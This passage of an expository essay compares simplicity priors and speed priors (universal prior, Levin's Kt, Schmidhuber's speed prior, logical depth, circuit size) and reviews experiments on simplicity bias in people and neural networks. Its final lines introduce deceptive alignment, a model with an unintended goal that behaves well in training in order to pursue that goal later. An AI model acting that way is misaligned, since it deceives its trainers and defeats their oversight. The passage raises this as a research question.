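An eavesdropper may know that a stream of bits comes from a secure generator and still have no better way to predict each bit than to treat it as a coin toss. Like the engineer, the eavesdropper uses a hypothesis that is certainly false. Physicists might be in the same position without knowing it. Schmidhuber encourages them to look for a generator behind radioactive decay, although he allows that the universe's algorithm might somehow be protected from discovery. A secure generator would need no special protection.

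One-way functions also make the order of the data important. Without a time limit, describing $x$ and then $y$ given $x$ takes about as many bits as describing $y$ and then $x$ given $y$. Now let $x$ be a random string of $n$ bits and let $y=f(x)$, where $f$ is a one-way function that gives every $n$-bit input a different $n$-bit output. Describing either string first takes about $n$ bits. If $x$ comes first, $y$ follows by a quick calculation. If $y$ comes first and time is unlimited, $x$ adds almost nothing, since a short program can try every input until one gives $y$. With a polynomial time limit, however, $x$ nearly always adds more than any fixed multiple of $\log n$ bits, because otherwise we could reverse $f$ quickly by trying all the short programs. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Longpré and Mocas (1993) with the general result that one-way functions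 destroy this symmetry for time-bounded complexity.

### When efficient universal prediction is possible

Prediction would be much easier if there were no one-way functions. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin argued that an efficient algorithm could then almost always estimate the probability of the next value in an unknown sequence, as long as the source of the sequence runs in a known polynomial time.

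Their idea is clearer if the function to reverse is the universal machine itself. Its input is a string of coin flips, which supplies both a program and that program's random choices, and its output is the data so far. An algorithm that can reverse such functions can pick at random among the inputs that would have produced the data, then keep running the machine from there to predict what comes next. In effect, this draws a sample from the posterior of the universal prior with a deadline.

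The converse also holds, because one-way functions can be used to generate data that no efficient algorithm can extrapolate. Universal prediction of this kind is therefore possible if and only if secure cryptography is impossible. The result guarantees success only "almost always", so the predictor may fail on some data, provided that the source rarely produces them.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, developed a general method for building strong learning algorithms on the assumption that no one-way function exists. They note in their slides that the earlier work gave high-level ideas without formal statements. "Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world where some NP problems are hard even in typical cases but no one-way functions exist. In such a world we could neither solve those problems nor keep secrets, but we could at least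 learn.

In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Liu and Pass proved that, for every polynomial deadline $t(n)\ge(1+\varepsilon)n$ with a fixed $\varepsilon>0$, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is "mildly hard on average" to compute. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) explains that this means there is some polynomial $p$ such that every efficient randomised algorithm gets $K^t(x)$ wrong with probability at least $1/p(n)$, for all sufficiently large $n$. The probability is over the algorithm's coin tosses and the choice of $x$, a uniformly random $n$-bit string.

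The problem can be at most mildly hard, because an algorithm that always answered "$n$ bits" would be roughly right on nearly all random strings. The hard part is recognising the few that compress.

Half of the equivalence is fairly easy to see using a function that takes a program and its length, and returns the length and whatever the program prints by the deadline. If we could reverse this function, we could look for a program of each length that prints $x$, and so find the shortest. The theorem doesn't directly apply to data like the sky survey, which are far from uniformly random.

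Goldberg and colleagues describe a more recent theorem that needs a stronger assumption. The assumption is that there is an efficient randomised algorithm that, given any string $x$ of $n$ bits and any deadline $t$, outputs a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)+O(\log n)$ with probability at least 2/3. The algorithm must work for every string, whereas the condition in Liu and Pass's theorem allows failures on a small fraction of them.

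Given that assumption, an efficient algorithm can predict the output of any randomised program of at most $s$ bits that runs within $t$ steps. The output comes in $m$ blocks, and the algorithm gives a distribution for the next block at a randomly chosen position. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the position and the data, this distribution gives every event a probability within $\varepsilon$ of its true probability. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in $s$, $t$, $m$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

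The method again samples from a universal prior with a deadline, which can take time exponential in the data's computational depth, roughly the number of bits we could cut from a description of the data by lifting the deadline. For a long history the depth can be as large as $s$, which would make the search impractically slow. The algorithm therefore gives the programs most of the history as input and requires them to reproduce only the most recent blocks. The whole sequence has a depth of at most about $s$ bits, spread over all its blocks, so once the sequence is long enough, a typical new block adds only about $\log t$ bits. A search that takes time exponential in $\log t$ is polynomial in $t$.

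"Polynomial" can still mean very slow. With one-bit blocks, a 1,000-bit source and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, Solomonoff induction needs about a million blocks, ignoring constant factors. The efficient version needs about $10^{14}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

If one-way functions exist, no algorithm can achieve this, and even much weaker kinds of learning are impossible. No efficient learner can do slightly better than guessing for every efficient way of generating rules and examples, even if we judge it only on its average success over both. Goldberg and colleagues add that this does not conflict with the practical success of machine learning. The impossible guarantee covers every rule that a small circuit can compute, and the algorithms in use are not known to meet it. The data people care about may be easier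 to learn than the output of a secure generator.

### Information for a bounded observer

Finzi and colleagues use the difference between bounded and unbounded reasoners to define a new measure of information in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. As in minimum message length, we look for the model that gives the shortest total description, but we consider only models that run within some time limit $T$. If $X$ is the random data and $|P|$ is the length of a model $P$, the best model is

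$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\text{ within time }T}\bigl\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}[-\log_2P(X)]\,\bigr\}$$

The epiplexity is $|P^*|$, the information in the model. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that this observer must treat as random.

If the million pseudorandom bits come from a fresh random seed each time, an observer who can't search through the seeds will find no better model than a fair coin, which takes only a few bits to state. The epiplexity is then close to zero, and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could use a model that contains the generator. That model takes about 744 bits, and the unknown seed accounts for the other 256. This observer therefore finds hundreds of bits of structure in the same source where the first found practically none.

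*From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses the measure to explain three puzzles about learning. In the classical theory, a deterministic calculation can't add information, yet programs improve by playing games against themselves and by training on artificial data. The order of the data also doesn't matter in the classical theory, but learners often depend on it, and one-way functions show how this can happen. Finally, a model trained only to match the probabilities of its data can learn subprograms that are useful elsewhere. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that they will be useful, because it measures how much structure an observer extracts, not whether that structure helps with a particular task.

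*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to markets and gives the example of a deterministic program that simulates financial crises. A risk model can learn from the program's output because it receives only the simulated events and has to find the pattern behind them within its own computing limits. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same output can fall sharply, even though the simulator has not changed.

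## If several costs count, how should they be weighed?

If running time or memory should count against a hypothesis, we still have to decide how much. The sky survey shows how much this choice matters. Each row of the table adds up the costs, in bits, in a different way, and the hypothesis with the lowest total is the most probable.

| Measure | Law | Backdrop | Recording | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
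| Length | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000,000 | Law |
| Length + log₂ time | 1,400 | 1,230 | 1,000,020 | Backdrop |
| Twice length + log₂ time | 2,400 | 2,430 | 2,000,020 | Law |
| Length + log₂ memory | 1,300 | 1,220 | 1,000,005 | Backdrop |
| Length + memory | about $2^{300}$ | 1,049,776 | 1,000,032 | Recording |
| Length + time | about $2^{400}$ | 1,073,743,024 | 2,048,576 | Recording |

Every row compares the same programs, and each program ranks first in two rows. The universal prior uses the first row, $S_{Kt}$ the second, Schmidhuber's speed prior the third and KS the fifth.

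### Break-even rates

Let $r$ be the number of bits of program length that we charge for each doubling of the running time. The backdrop is more probable than the law when

$$1{,}000+400r>1{,}200+30r,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad r>\frac{200}{370}\approx0.54$$

The penalty in $S_{Kt}$ is one bit per doubling of running time. In Schmidhuber's prior it is half a bit, relative to length, which is just below the break-even rate. For any two programs, the break-even rate is the difference in length divided by the number of doublings between their running times. The recording is 998,800 bits longer than the backdrop and ten doublings faster, so it would become more probable than the backdrop only if the penalty exceeded 99,880 bits per doubling.

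The same calculation for memory gives a break-even rate of 200/280, or about 0.71 bits per doubling. A prior can also penalize both running time and memory. At 0.4 bits per doubling of each, the law's total is 1,280 bits and the backdrop's is 1,220, so the backdrop is more probable, although neither penalty alone would have been enough to make it so. This partly double-counts, because a program that fills $2^{300}$ bits of memory must run for at least about $2^{300}$ steps.

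If the penalty is proportional to the number of steps rather than its logarithm, the law comes out more probable only when each step adds less than about $2^{-392}$ bits. Under KS, the backdrop would become more probable than the recording on a machine that needed 5% less memory for every task.

### What a better telescope can change

Under length plus the logarithm of time, the backdrop leads the law by 170 bits. Suppose a better telescope now resolves single stars in the nebulae, and some of them pulsate just as nearby stars do. The law program already computes those stars, so it needs no new rules. The backdrop program has to grow. If the new details take 300 more bits, its total rises to 1,530 and the law is ahead again, at 1,400. (The larger survey may take longer to compute, but even a thousandfold increase in steps adds only ten bits.)

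A defender of the backdrop can look for a shorter patch. If 50 bits account for everything the new telescope shows, the backdrop's total is 1,280, still lower than the law's. But the next telescope may require another patch, and once the patches add up to more than 170 bits, the law has the lower total.

Evidence can't do this when we penalize the amount of memory or time itself. Under length plus memory, the law's total is about $2^{300}$ bits. A recording's total is never much more than the length of the data, so the law could match it only if the survey grew to about $2^{300}$ bits. That is roughly Lloyd's estimate of how much information the matter and energy in the visible universe can hold. No telescope could ever collect enough data to make the galaxies more probable than a recording, and I think this is a good reason to reject the last two rows as measures of belief.

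### Sums and limits

Another way to combine costs is to set a limit on running time and compare the programs that finish within it by length alone. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, trace this idea to the 1965 paper in which Andrei Kolmogorov defined his measure of complexity. He noted that the definition ignores how hard it is to get from the program to the data, and planned to study how the length of the shortest program falls as the allowed difficulty rises, but he never published the study. Semenov and colleagues suggest that this may be because the answer depends on the machine and proofs about time limits soon run into the P versus NP problem.

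A limit and a sum can make different hypotheses the most probable even when we are free to adjust both. Suppose someone finds a fourth explanation of the survey, a 1,150-bit program that takes $2^{200}$ steps. With a limit of $2^{250}$ steps, it is the shortest program allowed and therefore the most probable. But a sum that adds a fixed penalty for each doubling of running time never ranks it first, because it beats the law only if the penalty is above 0.75 bits and beats the backdrop only if the penalty is below about 0.29 bits.

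A limit also gives every program that exceeds it a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. With a limit of $2^{100}$ steps, the law would therefore stay at zero, whereas under $S_{Kt}$ 170 bits of evidence would be enough to overcome its low prior probability.

Both methods miss some patterns. Suppose the limit is $2^{100}$ steps, and consider the first million-bit string, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than a million bits can print within the limit. Such a string must exist, because there are more million-bit strings than shorter programs. This description can be written as a short program that prints the string, but running it means trying about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs. Under the limit, the best explanation of the string is therefore a program that stores it verbatim. Levin's sum does no better, because it adds about a million bits for the search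 time. Only the universal prior gives the short program its full weight.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett keeps length and time separate. In the 1970s he proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest programs for some data. A simple version is

$$D_s(x)=\min\{\,t(p,x) : U(p)=x,\ |p|\le K(x)+s\,\}$$

so we look at every program within $s$ bits of the shortest and take the fastest. If the law program is the shortest one for the sky survey, the survey has a depth of $2^{400}$ steps for any $s$ below 200. From 200 bits onwards the backdrop program qualifies, and the depth drops to $2^{30}$.

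The allowance of $s$ bits is needed because the running time of the single shortest program is unstable. If the backdrop program were one bit longer than the law program, a trivial change in the data or the machine could make it the shorter one and change the depth from $2^{400}$ to $2^{30}$. The allowance doesn't remove every jump, since *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) proves that raising $s$ by a single bit can still change the depth enormously.

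In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett gives a version based on probability. Data are $t$ deep with $b$ bits of confidence if programs that finish within $t$ steps contribute less than $2^{-b}$ of the data's total probability under the universal prior. This accounts for fast programs that are each improbable but very numerous. If $2^{200}$ different backdrop programs printed the survey, they would together be as probable as the law, and we could no longer infer a long history from the survey.

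On this view, a long computation is a sign of a long history. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain except as a product of evolution. The fragments of a smashed piece of glass fit each other in great detail, but they are not deep, since a hammer can produce them in a moment. Even a rock whose isotopes show that it solidified long ago is shallow if a computer can quickly reproduce its ageing.

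Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He calls this the slow growth law. In his example, the second law of thermodynamics would allow a flask of sterile nutrients to turn into a culture of bacteria, but the slow growth law prevents this from happening quickly unless somebody adds a bacterium. Bacteria can then fill the flask within hours, because the first cell was already deep.

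Depth takes the universal prior for granted, so it gives no independent argument against speed priors. It treats quick origins as implausible because their programs are longer, and gives running time no weight. In his 2018 slides, Bennett prefers the most economical hypothesis even if the path from it to the observations is long and complicated. $S_{Kt}$ would penalize the evolutionary explanation of the fossil for its running time, but the two priors would still agree in most such cases. A program that produced the fossil without the evolution would have to store the fossil's anatomy or use a shortcut to generate it. If this took more than a few hundred extra bits, evolution would be the more probable explanation under $S_{Kt}$ as well.

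In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett counts it as an advantage that depth imposes no "arbitrary rate of exchange" between the strength of the evidence and the amount of computation it points to. That works for describing an object, but a prior has to give each hypothesis a single number. If we refuse to trade length against time, we can call a program worse only when another is both shorter and faster, and none of the three explanations of the survey is both shorter and faster than another.

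Bennett did define a version of depth with a single number, which *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) describes. It averages the reciprocals of the running times, giving each program its usual weight, and then takes the reciprocal of the average:

$$D_{\text{rmr}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{p\to x}2^{-|p|}}{\sum_{p\to x}2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)}$$

The reciprocals are necessary because slow, long programs would dominate an ordinary average. But the denominator is exactly $S_{Kt}$, so one bit of program length again counts the same as a doubling of running time. For the sky survey the formula gives about $2^{230}$ steps, which is not the running time of any of the three programs.

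### Does anything fix the rate?

The best-known reason for penalizing a hypothesis by one bit per doubling of its running time is the time Levin search takes, and the same reasoning supports a penalty for every bit of memory. Somebody short of time would then believe in the backdrop, and somebody short of storage would believe in the recording. The penalties would depend on which resource the searcher lacks, which has very little to do with what the sky is like.

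Schmidhuber postulates that all the data that take more than $t$ steps to compute have a combined probability of at most about $1/t$. This is a claim about the world, but it doesn't fix the rate either. Filan and colleagues knew of only two priors that satisfy the postulate and also let only the fastest programs matter in the limit, $S_{Kt}$ and Schmidhuber's own. However, their proofs still work if we give a program the weight $2^{-3|p|}/t$ or $2^{-4|p|}/t$. Under these priors, doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding a third or a quarter of a bit to its length. The postulate therefore allows rates above and below 0.54.

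The machine matters too. Bennett gives the example of a machine that needs $t^2+4t+23$ steps to do what another does in $t$. Squaring the running time doubles its logarithm, so the law's time charge rises from 400 bits to 800 and the backdrop's from 30 to 60. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the totals on the slower machine are then 2,800 for the law and 2,460 for the backdrop. The law was ahead on the faster machine. (The interpreter adds the same length to both programs, so it makes no difference here.)

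We could refuse to use slow machines. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes what Bennett called fast universal machines, which can simulate any other machine with at most a linear slowdown. If everything takes a hundred times as long, every program's charge rises by the same 6.6 bits and the ranking doesn't change. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) uses a slightly worse machine, which slows programs by a logarithmic factor. If $t$ steps become $t\log_2t$, the law's charge rises by 8.6 bits and the backdrop's by 4.9, which is far too little to overturn a lead of 170. Excluding slow machines therefore keeps the rate fairly stable among ordinary machines, but we would still have to choose a starting rate and decide whether to allow a quantum computer.

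The choice of machine also hardly matters if we measure time as *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) does, where a running time of $N$ steps is measured by the length of the shortest program that runs for at least $N$ steps and then halts. On this scale, $2^{400}$ steps is a short time, because a program that runs that long needs only a counting loop and the number 400. Suppose that program takes 60 bits. The law's total would then be at most 1,060 bits, and the backdrop's would be at least 1,200. In general, the penalty for running time can't exceed the length of the program being penalized, because that program itself runs for the required time. The scale therefore removes the disagreement between machines by eliminating nearly all of the penalty.

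### Counting gates and wires

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. A circuit can describe the sky survey by taking the position of a bit, written in 20 binary digits, and returning the bit at that position. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) proposes replacing program length with the number of gates in the smallest such circuit. The circuit has no loops, so each gate runs once per answer. The number of gates therefore reflects both the size of the description and the amount of computing, and we don't have to choose how to weigh one against the other.

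But this definition contains a hidden rate. Bennett points out that the number of gates measures computation, while their types and positions are a form of description that circuit size leaves out. A million gates connected at random take around 40 million bits to describe, since each gate has two inputs and it takes about 20 bits to say where each input comes from. A million gates in a repeating grid may take only a few hundred bits, yet both circuits have the same size. This is a serious defect in a simplicity prior, because a law that holds everywhere has to be built again for each place and moment, and repeating the same law counts as no simpler than using a different one each time. Bennett's remedy is to let a fixed, simple rule determine the layout.

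The closest measure for programs is KT, which adds the program's length to the time it needs to produce any one bit of the data. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* gives the known relation between the two. If $\kappa$ is the KT of the data, $s$ the number of gates and $m$ the number of digits in a position, then for some constant $C$

$$s\le C\kappa^2(\kappa^2+m),\qquad \kappa\le Cs^2(\log s+\log m)$$

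Suppose the backdrop program can compute each bit of the picture separately, in about a thousand steps. Its total under KT is then around 2,200 bits, while the recording's is still about a million, so the backdrop wins. The recording won in the last row of the table because the backdrop's total there included the time to compute the whole picture. The relation between KT and circuit size is too loose to establish the same ranking for circuits. With $\kappa=2{,}200$, it guarantees only that some circuit has at most about $2\times10^{13}$ gates, times the constant, whereas a circuit that simply stores the survey needs about three million.

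The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it, which determines how long the circuit takes to run if all the gates can work at once. (Logical depth is an unrelated concept.) A stored table is very shallow, because twenty rounds of choosing between two halves are enough to find any bit among a million. A prior that penalized only depth would therefore barely penalize memorizing.

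Adding program length to the logarithm of depth gives a less predictable result. If the universe computes all its regions in parallel and takes one step per Planck time, the law needs about $10^{61}$ layers, which adds 203 bits instead of 400. If the backdrop also computes all its bits in parallel, in about a thousand layers, that adds 10 bits. The totals are 1,203 for the law and 1,210 for the backdrop. The backdrop led by 170 bits when we counted all the work, but that lead disappears when we count only elapsed time.

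Signals also take time to travel along the wires of a real circuit. In three dimensions, the time to fetch a bit from a store of $n$ bits grows at least like the cube root of $n$, or like the square root if the machine has to lose heat through its surface, which limits how tightly its parts can be packed. Some people have therefore proposed making hypotheses more probable the faster a physically possible machine could compute them. This discourages huge tables, but not small ones. Ignoring constant factors, fetching a bit of the survey from a three-dimensional store takes about 100 steps, while the backdrop takes a thousand steps to compute it. The recording would be slower only for surveys of more than a billion bits. The proposal also assumes particular physics, such as three-dimensional space and a maximum signal speed, which people learned from the evidence that the prior is supposed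 to precede.

### Charging a little or nothing

The best argument for weighing costs together is that leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. A prior that counts only length does not penalize computation, however much a hypothesis requires, so Pascal's mugger can promise far larger payoffs without his claim becoming much less probable. A logarithmic penalty, which subtracts a fixed number of bits for each doubling of computation, prevents this. Even for a universe of $2^{400}$ steps, a predictor loses only a few hundred bits, which ordinary evidence can make up for. The exact penalty seldom matters. In the example of the law and the recording, the law is more probable at any penalty below about 2,600 bits per doubling.

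The best argument for counting only program length is that the weight given to running time decides the result when two hypotheses are close, which is when we most need a reason for that weight. Changing the machine also affects program length, but only up to a fixed limit for any two machines, while its effect on a running-time penalty grows with the computation. A hypothesis that takes more computing doesn't have to assume anything more, so without a convincing argument for some other weight, zero is the natural choice.

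Someone who can't decide on a rate might average over several. This is close to using the lowest of them, for the same reason that a little doubt about the speed prior was enough to put the law ahead. With 99% weight on a rate of one bit per doubling and 1% on a rate of 0.3 bits, the law is ahead by roughly 89 bits.

The same thing happens with the mugger. If we give even 1% probability to the view that only program length should count, his threat keeps at least about 1% of the probability it had under the universal prior. With $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ lives at stake, making the threat a hundred times less probable makes no practical difference.

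## Which measures fit what people and learning systems prefer?

No argument has settled how much running time or memory should count, so we might look instead at which hypotheses successful learners prefer. Experiments on these preferences mainly describe the learner. If people find short rules easier to learn than long ones, it may be because short rules take less effort to remember, whether or not they are true more often. A learner's preference is evidence about the world only where the learner also predicts well. It can't help us choose between the law and the backdrop, because both print the same survey.

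### Amoebas and tones

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, showed people drawings of imaginary amoebas that differed in three or four features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. A logical rule defined each species. Participants spent 10 to 20 seconds studying a screen that showed every possible amoeba, grouped into members and non-members of a species, and then sorted them from memory.

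Feldman measured a rule by how many times its shortest formula mentions a feature. "Large and dark, or large and pale" reduces to "large", so its length is 1. "Large and dark, or small and pale" has no shorter equivalent, so its length is 4. (Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate methods such as factoring.)

The study covered 41 types of rule in six families, with 20 to 57 participants per family. People made more mistakes on rules whose shortest formula was longer. Within a family, length explained between 37% and 98% of the variation in average scores. Across all the rules, length and whether the species was the smaller or larger group on the screen together explained about half the variation. People did better when the species was the smaller group. This may be why "large and dark" is easier to learn than "large or dark", a difference that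 had puzzled psychologists because the two formulas are equally long.

In a commentary titled *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond logical rules of this kind. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) found that description length also accounted well for how people learn categories that vary along two dimensions, including very irregular ones.

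The amoeba experiment can't separate program length from running time. A logical formula has no loops, so checking an amoeba against it takes at most about one step for each feature it mentions, and a long formula is usually also slow to check. Bradmetz and Mathy (2008), in *Response times seen as decompression times in Boolean concept use*, measured how long students took to classify examples in three experiments, with 65, 49 and 84 students, and treated this as the time needed to unpack a stored rule. A model that handled the information one piece at a time, in a fixed order, fitted the response times better than a model in which people compare each case with remembered examples. But their model directly links the time needed to compress examples into a rule with the time needed to unpack the rule, so length and time still rise together.

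Sequences of tones separate the measures a little better. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) played people a sequence of two tones, A and B, over and over, and asked them to respond when a tone was wrong. They measured each sequence by its shortest description in a small language. The language has instructions to stay on the same tone and to switch to the other one, and it can repeat any group of instructions a stated number of times. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to the description's length, and each repeat count adds the number of digits in it.

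For ten sequences of 16 tones, description length had a correlation of 0.98 with performance, a score that combines speed and errors, and 0.94 with people's own ratings of complexity. For twelve sequences of 12 tones, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.61. For sequences of six tones, the effect of description length disappeared once Planton and colleagues left out AAAAAA. People can probably hold six tones in mind verbatim and need a rule only for longer sequences.

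A program in this language prints a tone every few steps, so all the 16-tone sequences take about the same time to produce. Running time therefore can't explain why people caught only 41% of the wrong tones at the highest level of complexity but did far better on the simple sequences. Doubling the number of tones seems to matter little when the description stays short. The average score was 766 milliseconds for AAAAAABBBBBB and 778 for ABAAAB, which is half as long but takes more instructions to describe. Different people heard the two sequences, so the comparison is rough. These results count against a heavy penalty for time, but not against the penalty in $S_{Kt}$, which would add only one bit for the extra tones.

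These experiments provide less evidence about memory. To remember a complex sequence, people mostly have to hold its rule in mind. Psychologists would call this a load on working memory, but for a program it counts as length. The scratch work needed to apply the rule is a separate cost, and none of the experiments varied it independently.

Planton and colleagues also compared their measure with six others. One was an estimate of $K$, based on how often small, randomly chosen computing machines print a given sequence. It was available only for the shorter sequences and fitted people's performance less well, partly because it gives every 12-tone sequence a far higher complexity than any six-tone one. Another was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new pieces found while scanning a sequence. It was one of the two worst-fitting measures in data from 113 participants. It gives AABBAABBAABBAABB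 a high complexity, though people find that sequence easy.

Planton and colleagues got the best fit from a modified version of their own measure. The shortest description of ABBAAB divides it into AB, BA and AB, which splits up the pairs BB and AA. People found sequences like this harder than their description lengths predicted, and the fit improved when the measure allowed only descriptions that kept runs of the same tone whole. A 16-tone sequence can have tens of thousands of descriptions, so people probably settle for a fairly short one that is easy to find. The computation needed to find a program therefore seems to affect people's preferences, even where the computation needed to run it does not.

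Planton and colleagues invented the language and chose the longer sequences themselves, which could have favoured their theory, although they tested every suitable sequence of six and eight tones. Their language also can't express a short program that runs for a long time, so the experiments leave out the cases in which length and time differ most. The digits of $\pi$ are an everyday example. A short program prints a thousand of them, but it doesn't help people recite them, because even someone who knows the formula can't do the calculation in their head quickly enough. They have to memorize the digits one by one instead.

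### Simple outputs from random inputs

Under the universal prior, coin flips fed to a universal machine produce simple strings more often than complex ones. Many ordinary processes seem to behave in a similar way, even though they are far from being universal machines. If we choose the inputs of such a process at random, the probability of an output $x$ has an upper limit of roughly

$$P(x)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

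where $\tilde K(x)$ is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the process. This is the simplicity-bias bound. Since $K$ is uncomputable, researchers usually estimate it with a version of Lempel–Ziv complexity, scaled so that $a$ should be 1, and set $b$ to 0. Each extra bit of estimated complexity then halves the highest probability an output can have.

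The bound is weaker than the coding theorem, which also guarantees that simple strings are probable. Under the bound, a simple output can be very rare if the process can hardly produce it. Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, list conditions under which they expect the bound to be useful. There should be many possible outputs and many more inputs than outputs. The process must be simple, since a complicated one could favour any output. It also shouldn't produce strings like the digits of $\pi$, whose simplicity Lempel–Ziv can't detect.

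They tested the bound on the logistic map, a formula from chaos theory that turns each number into the next:

$$x_{k+1}=\mu x_k(1-x_k)$$

They picked $\mu$ and the starting value at random a million times, skipped the first 50 numbers, and recorded each of the next 25 as 1 if it was at least 0.5 and as 0 otherwise. With $\mu$ anywhere from 0 to 4, simple strings such as all zeros were common, and the most probable strings at each level of complexity lay close to the predicted line. A line fitted to the data was less steep, with probability falling by a factor of about 1.5 per bit of complexity instead of 2. That may be partly because a million samples can't reveal probabilities below one in a million.

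With $\mu$ fixed at 4, where nearly every sequence is chaotic, the strings were about equally probable, so the bias disappeared. Two of the four other maps showed the bias. Simplicity bias is therefore common but not universal, and nobody fully understands which processes have it.

This test can't show whether running time matters, because every string took the same 75 rounds of the same formula. Memory use hardly varied either. The experiment could only reveal a preference for short descriptions, or for whatever Lempel–Ziv measures instead.

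Dingle, Kamal and Hamzi (2022), in *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series*, used the bound to make predictions about real data. They took about 36,000 World Bank series on subjects such as health, energy and employment, and turned 15 years of each into a string of 0s and 1s. In one version, a 1 meant that the year's value was above the series average. Given two strings, they guessed that the simpler one was more common and were right about 80% of the time, without using past data to learn which patterns were likely.

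That is good evidence that simple patterns are more common in data of this kind. But many of these quantities change slowly, so a year above the average tends to follow another, and the resulting strings have long runs and therefore low complexity. Among strings with the same estimated complexity, the rarer ones seemed to switch between 0 and 1 more often, so counting switches might have predicted which strings are common nearly as well as estimating complexity did.

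### Neural networks with random weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and adjustable weights determine which function it computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, set the weights of a small network at random 100 million times to see which functions it tended to compute. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, which gives 128 possible cases, so they could write each function as a string of 128 bits, one for each case. They estimated each string's complexity with Lempel–Ziv.

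There are $2^{128}$ such functions, and almost all of them look random. If they had been equally probable, the network would almost never have computed a simple one. Instead, the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its estimated complexity. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two effects cancelled, and the network was about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

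To test whether this bias helps learning, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About $2^{64}$ functions fit any such training set, so a learner that picked among them at random would do no better than guessing. The trained networks did much better than that when the function they had to learn was simple. Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. These networks did much worse on simple functions, and both versions did badly on very complex ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because they changed the bias directly and the predictions got worse.

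Even with the weakened bias, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average one, but this was not enough, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Suppose the probability falls as $2^{-0.9K}$ instead of $2^{-K}$. A particular function of 20 bits is then $2^{90}$ times as probable as a particular function of 120 bits. But there are about $2^{100}$ times as many functions of 120 bits, so together they are about a thousand times as probable as all the 20-bit functions. A learner with this bias will usually find a complex function that fits the training cases and gets the rest wrong. If the probability falls too steeply, as it does when Schmidhuber's speed prior counts each bit twice, the learner will have trouble finding complex functions when they are the right ones. Mingard and colleagues mention this danger but couldn't strengthen the bias of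 their networks enough to test it.

They also tried setting a limit on complexity and discarding every function above it. A learner with no other preference made more and more mistakes as they raised the limit past the complexity of the true function. The network with the strong bias hardly got worse, because it seldom learned complex functions even when the limit allowed them. For this network, a gradual preference worked about as well as a well-chosen limit, and it didn't require knowing the right limit in advance.

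Similarly, larger networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits and small photographs predicted less well when Mingard and colleagues chose starting weights that made complex functions more likely. In these tests, the researchers estimated complexity from the density of the boundaries between categories, because Lempel–Ziv did not suit the problem.

The "no free lunch" theorem implies that the success of these networks depends on the data as well as on their bias. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity do well on photographs and on many scientific problems, which suggests that the patterns in those data are simple in roughly the sense that the networks favour.

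The experiments don't show whether a prior should also penalize time, because a network of a given size does the same number of multiplications and uses the same memory whichever function it computes. Its size acts as a deadline, since it can't carry out a calculation that needs more steps than its layers provide. Among the functions it can compute, it favours those that look simple. If this preference resembles any complexity measure for programs, it's probably $K^t$, the length of the shortest program that meets a deadline, rather than the universal prior or $S_{Kt}$.

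Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used a measure closer to running time. They extracted 10,000 features, such as a patch of grassy colour or the shape of an ear, from one network that classifies photographs. They rated a feature as simple if a basic readout could find it after a few layers, and as complex if it became available only near the final layer. Simple features appeared earlier in training than complex ones. The network's decisions also depended less on complex features, and the important features became available at earlier layers as training went on.

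This network preferred features that took fewer layers to compute. But features that need more layers also depend on more weights and therefore have longer descriptions, so the preference could still be for short descriptions. The study covered a single network and measured which features it used, without changing how much computation they needed.

### Would a preference for speed prevent deception?

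Some AI safety researchers want to know the answer because they might be able to choose between the two preferences when they train a model. They worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its trainers didn't intend and behaves well during training because it expects this to serve the goal later.

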